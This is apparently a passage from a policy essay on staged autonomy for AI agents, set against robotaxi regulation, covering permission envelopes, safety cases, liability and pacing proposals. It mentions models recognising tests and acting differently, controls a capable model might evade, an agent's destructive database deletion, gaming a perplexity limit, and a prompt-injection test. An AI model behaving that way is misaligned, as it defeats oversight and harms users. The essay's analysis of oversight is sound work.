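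### What a quick narrowing cannot repair

A restriction prevents only later harm. If a car had struck a road worker on November 5, an order on November 6 would not have helped that person. Being able to reverse a permission quickly is therefore a good reason to accept less proof of safety when early failures are likely to be mild, such as a car that stops and blocks a lane, but not when the first failure could kill someone.

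Six days is far too long for a coding agent, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. The vendor can at least send an update to nearly every user, and faster than a carmaker can. Authorities have much less power to act, because there is no permit for them to restrict. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but that is a drastic response to a permission setting.

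Some expansions of unsupervised operation also remove the means of returning to human control, as when Tesla built the Cybercab without a steering wheel. If authorities narrowed the limits, households that had sold a car because robotaxis were available would also need time to adjust, as would engineering teams that no longer had anyone used to checking an agent's commands.

The fault also still has to be found after a restriction. When the DMV took driverless cars off freeways, it stopped the unsupervised driving that would eventually show whether a new fix works. Tests with specialists can replace only some of that driving, because the specialist will usually intervene before the car enters a work zone.

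### When many people depend on the service

Regulators may hesitate to restrict a service that many people use. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, and it kept growing while its freeway problem was unresolved. The CPUC approved Waymo's August expansion about two weeks after public freeway rides resumed. For driving safety, it relied on a DMV decision made before any of the listed entries. Lambert reported another large expansion nine days before the cars entered the closure on Highway 101.

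Each new service area adds riders, depot workers and businesses that would lose something if the state intervened. The number of competitors also matters. When the DMV suspended Cruise, people in San Francisco could still ride in a Waymo. But a paper from the California State Assembly described Waymo as the only driverless-car company with a deployment permit, so suspending it might leave them with no driverless service.

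As a service grows and more people notice it, it attracts more complaints as well as more support. Barmann reported that after disabled Waymo cars apparently added to heavy congestion on July 4, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new rules on large events and emergencies, and a local congressman proposed national standards.

If dependence makes regulators timid, they would act more slowly as fleets grow, or choose weaker measures for similar faults. So far the DMV has acted faster against Waymo than it did against the much smaller Cruise, but with a milder measure. It closed one type of road to Waymo and left the rest of the business running, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless permit after one person had been badly hurt. Two cases with such different harms can't settle whether dependence makes regulators timid, but they suggest that regulators will act sooner if they have a measure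 that causes riders little disruption.

An authority could also commit to a limit before a service has many customers. A permit might state, for example, that two entries into closed work zones within 30 days suspend driverless freeway trips until California's DMV agrees to their return. The rule would have to count incidents in other states, because the six entries in April happened in Arizona. The suspension would then have begun by April 19, and Waymo would have needed the DMV's agreement before sending its cars back onto the freeway where seven of them entered closed lanes on May 18.

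## What carries over to more capable AI

The lessons from cars and coding agents apply to more capable AI only as far as the new systems resemble the old ones. A car company could list the conditions its system was built for, the car drove the same way in tests as on the road, people soon noticed a crash, and each expansion took long enough for the company to learn from the one before. None of this is certain for an AI agent, a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks.

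### Listing what an agent may do

An agent's tasks are much harder to list than the roads, speeds and weather for which a company designs a robotaxi. An instruction to sort out a customer's complaint could lead an agent to read emails, change a record or issue a refund. With only 20 commands available, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of ten. Most would be pointless, but some would cause harm through steps that may be fine on their own. For example, an agent could read a customer list and then email it to a stranger.

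An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system works well. Listing what an agent can reach, such as particular files, accounts, commands and sums of money, is easier than describing those conditions. Restricting the agent to that list limits how much damage it can do, but the list doesn't show when the agent works well.

The agent also has to be unable to get around the list. The deletion at PocketOS suggests that instructing an agent to stay within limits is weak protection. The database itself should block forbidden commands.

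### Tests that the system may recognise

Engineers programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that some AI models, without being programmed to, raise the possibility that they are in a test.

If an agent does nothing harmful in 3,000 test tasks, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful actions is one per 1,000 tasks. But if it recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those only for that reason, just 300 tasks count as evidence, and the limit rises to one per 100. An agent may also suspect a test without behaving differently, and one that suspects a test during real work might behave well there too. The test score alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

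A company can reduce the problem by collecting evidence from ordinary work while a person still approves the results. That makes a supervised period more valuable for agents than for cars, even if the supervisor misses many mistakes.

### Errors that surface late

A wrong figure in a company's accounts may go unnoticed until the end of the year. If errors surface after τ days on average, with the same chance of discovery each day, then at the end of a steady trial lasting T days the share of its errors that people have discovered is

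1 − (τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ)).

When T and τ are both 30 days, the share is 37%. If the company waits another 60 days before judging the same trial, the share rises to 91%. A clean result on the last day of a trial is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

By then, restoring the old data may not be enough, because it doesn't retrieve money or a parcel already sent to the wrong person.

### Copies and permissions

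A software vendor can copy an agent or give it a new permission within a day, so companies that want to expand the use of agents in small steps have to impose those steps deliberately.

An agent may also start other agents. If a rule lets each agent change 50 records an hour, an agent and the 19 helpers it starts can together change 1,000, so the limit has to apply to the whole group.

### Levels of autonomy

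Engineers have ranked degrees of automation since the 1970s, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels for remotely controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents has five levels.

| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | It acts on the user's commands |
| 2 | Collaborator | It plans and works with the user, who can take over at any time |
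| 3 | Consultant | It leads the work but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | It involves the user only after a failure, in a risky situation or when it needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | It does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues placed the coding agent Devin at Level 4 and Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, at Level 5. Voyager has more autonomy than Devin but can do far less harm, so the level is a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what the agent has access to. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own agents, uses the same five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

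Feng and colleagues leave open the question of how to keep Level 4 users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. Of the problems that carry over from cars, this one changes the least.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes separating what an agent may take part in from how independently it may act. At level A1, the agent can only analyse and propose. At A2 it acts after a person approves, and at A3 it acts alone within set limits. At A4 it may also delegate part of its authority to other agents. A company could therefore let an agent correct addresses at A3 while keeping it at A1 for refunds.

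### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

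The evidence on coding agents complicates the claim that giving up control always adds risk. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check missed far fewer dangerous commands than the people approving commands did. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that they don't object to such a check because it is a predefined constraint. Their argument applies more directly to a developer who turns off every permission check on a computer that holds live passwords, which anyone can do today.

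*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, finds no fully autonomous agents in operation. But one scale it describes uses that term only for systems that can perform all tasks without oversight. A ban using this definition would affect nobody yet, while one using Mitchell and colleagues' definition might already apply to some users.

### Safety cases for AI

Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen adapted the safety case to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They described four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that other AI systems with a good record rate it as safe.

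A developer can test fairly directly whether a model is unable to cause serious harm, but a safety case based on inability stops working as models improve. The developer then has to rely on controls, which a capable model might get around, or on the model's trustworthiness, which is hard to establish if the model can recognise tests. The safety case therefore gets harder to write as the model becomes more useful, whereas a robotaxi company's gets easier as its cars drive better.

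Larsen has since become sceptical of using safety cases to decide how fast AI should advance. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on a measured number.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

The Miami jury divided responsibility for the Benavides crash between the driver and Tesla. Responsibility for an agent's actions may be divided among the developer of the model, the vendor of the product and the customer who gave the agent access.

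Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to keep liability based on fault, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with a safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his proposal and agrees, but adds that liability can't ensure safety by itself because the incentives don't line up. One reason is that a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

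A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Victims would then have less work to do to find out who was careless. Developers would also have a reason to restrict what customers let their agents do, though customers who expected the developer to pay might take less care. These effects would depend heavily on the details of the rule. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews an earlier blueprint for regulating AI and notes that liability was meant to create consequences for breaching the other duties, but that the blueprint stated it only as a principle.

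### Limits on capability

In November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways to slow the advance of the most capable models. Some of their measures limit what models can do, and others limit what companies may do with models they already have. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was a limit of the second kind, because the model still existed.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described the company's proposed shared rules as limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled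 *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a measure from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Better models score lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores even though they show competitors where it stands.

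The scores came from 13 models that OpenAI tested on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

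Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but objected that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on pretraining alone would therefore push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

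A developer could also make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives Z a probability of zero even where Z is correct, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

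Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, then use them all at once when it loosened. They still support the proposal, because the delay has value and others could improve the standard later.

### Limits on use

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. The law would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release. Amodei says he wants a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

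Under the proposed speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, which is the model's most consequential use. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if every developer observed it from January 2027. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Both figures are the middle of a wide range, and Lifland considers the longer wait a good start but too short.

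Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days because research continues in the meantime, though this is probably a slight underestimate. A delay can therefore set one company back substantially and still make little difference to everyone else. Lifland would rather pause AI research soon and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

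Someone must be able to check each of these limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures from inside the company.

An earlier assessment shows how much the public might learn from such an arrangement. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about the risk from AI speeding up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose the removals and describe what was missing. The Dutch vehicle authority released less than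 that about its tests of Tesla's FSD.

### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
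|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the type approval that European carmakers need. The SAFE AI Act also covers models that a company uses only internally, and it would let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think such a requirement could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft therefore combines limits on capability with limits on use.

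None of the three was close to becoming law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with sponsors from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on November 19, had one Republican backer.

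Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If OpenAI's log-perplexity kept falling at its recent rate, it would fall as much in those 18 months as it would have in more than ten years at the earlier rate.

The regulator would also need enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows. It added that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

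These bills mainly concern what developers do with their models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none would require a customer to get approval before giving an agent access to a live database. Many expansions of unsupervised operation will happen when companies that have never trained a model give agents this kind of access.

### An agent that may change a live database

An imaginary online shop uses an agent to read customers' messages and propose corrections to their orders. An engineer checks each proposal and enters it. The shop now wants the agent to make some of the changes itself, which would move it from A1 to A3. The written envelope might look like this.

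| Part of the envelope | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Correct the delivery address on one unshipped order, for the customer who placed it |
| Volume | 100 changes a day, counting every copy of the agent |
| Forbidden | Deletions, prices, payments, backups, other accounts' passwords and starting other agents |
| Duration | Only while an engineer is on call; the permission expires after six months |
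| Fallback | The agent goes back to proposing changes, and an engineer can restore the old values |

The agent's database account allows only the permitted action, so the agent can enter at most 100 wrong addresses in a day. The warehouse waits two hours before shipping an order that the agent has changed, so that the fallback is useful.

Before the trial, the shop decides that it will accept fewer than one harmful change per 1,000 and wants 95% confidence. It therefore needs about 3,000 proposals without a harmful one, or 30 days' work. It has to count harmful proposals that an engineer rejects, because nobody will be there to reject them later. Suppose the engineers caught none of the errors, and errors took 30 days to surface on average. If no errors had surfaced by the last day, the shop could conclude only that the rate was below about one per 370. If none surfaced in the next two months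 either, that limit would fall to about one per 910. To reach its target, the shop therefore needs slightly more than 3,000 proposals as well as the two-month wait.

The shop also slips some wrong proposals into the engineers' queue to measure how many they catch. Because any customer can write to the agent, the shop tests whether a message can trick it into sending somebody else's parcel to a thief.

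The head of customer operations, whose department deals with lost parcels, makes the decision. The head of security can veto it. The team that built the agent and the company that sells it present evidence but have no vote, because both benefit from approval.

Each week the team reports how many changes the agent made, how many the engineers reversed, how long errors took to surface, and every forbidden action the database blocked. A blocked attempt does no harm, but it is an early warning, as when a robotaxi enters a closed lane without hitting anything. If a customer loses a parcel, the shop tells the customer and the agent's vendor.

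The agent automatically goes back to proposing changes, rather than making them itself, if it ever tries to use another account's password, if the monitoring fails, or if seven harmful changes are discovered within 30 days. An agent exactly at the accepted limit would make three harmful changes a month on average and would reach seven by chance in only about 3% of months. If its error rate tripled, it would reach seven in about 79% of months, ignoring the delay in finding errors. Only the head of customer operations can restore the agent's permission to make changes itself.

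When the model changes, the shop needs new evidence about the agent's judgement, but the limits on the database account still apply. Repeating the whole process would take three months, so if the vendor released a new model every two months, the agent would never get permission to act alone. The shop could instead run the new model on the recorded messages, using a copy of the database, and then have engineers approve its changes for a week. Seven hundred changes without a harmful one would support an upper limit of about one harmful change per 230, so the shop might start the new model at 20 changes a day. The shop would also want a contract that keeps the old model available for longer.

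### Where the three views would decide differently

Someone who favours widening under supervision would still have an engineer approve every change but let the agent work on refunds and prices at once, so that the shop learns from many kinds of mistake. The approval requirement would end when engineers seldom had to correct anything, but they may make few corrections because they have stopped reading the proposals. If they caught only a fifth of the wrong proposals planted in their queue, letting the agent work on both refunds and prices would be unsafe even with an engineer approving every change.

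The written envelope above follows the safety-case approach. The shop starts with one kind of change and removes the engineer's approval when the evidence meets a standard the shop set in advance. It adds refunds later, with a separate argument. The shop also decides how many lost parcels are acceptable, and its customers never see that number.

People who favour public approval would ask who suffers from a mistake and whether they had a choice. They might not require approval for the shop, since a customer can claim a refund and buy elsewhere. If the database held prescriptions or welfare payments, they would want an authority to agree before the agent changed anything by itself.

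An authority could not examine every database, but it could approve standard operating limits for each kind of record, much as a vehicle authority approves a type of car, and let any organisation that stays within them proceed. Each new AI model would require another review. If that review took as long as RDW's review of FSD, the vendor would probably have replaced the model before it was finished.
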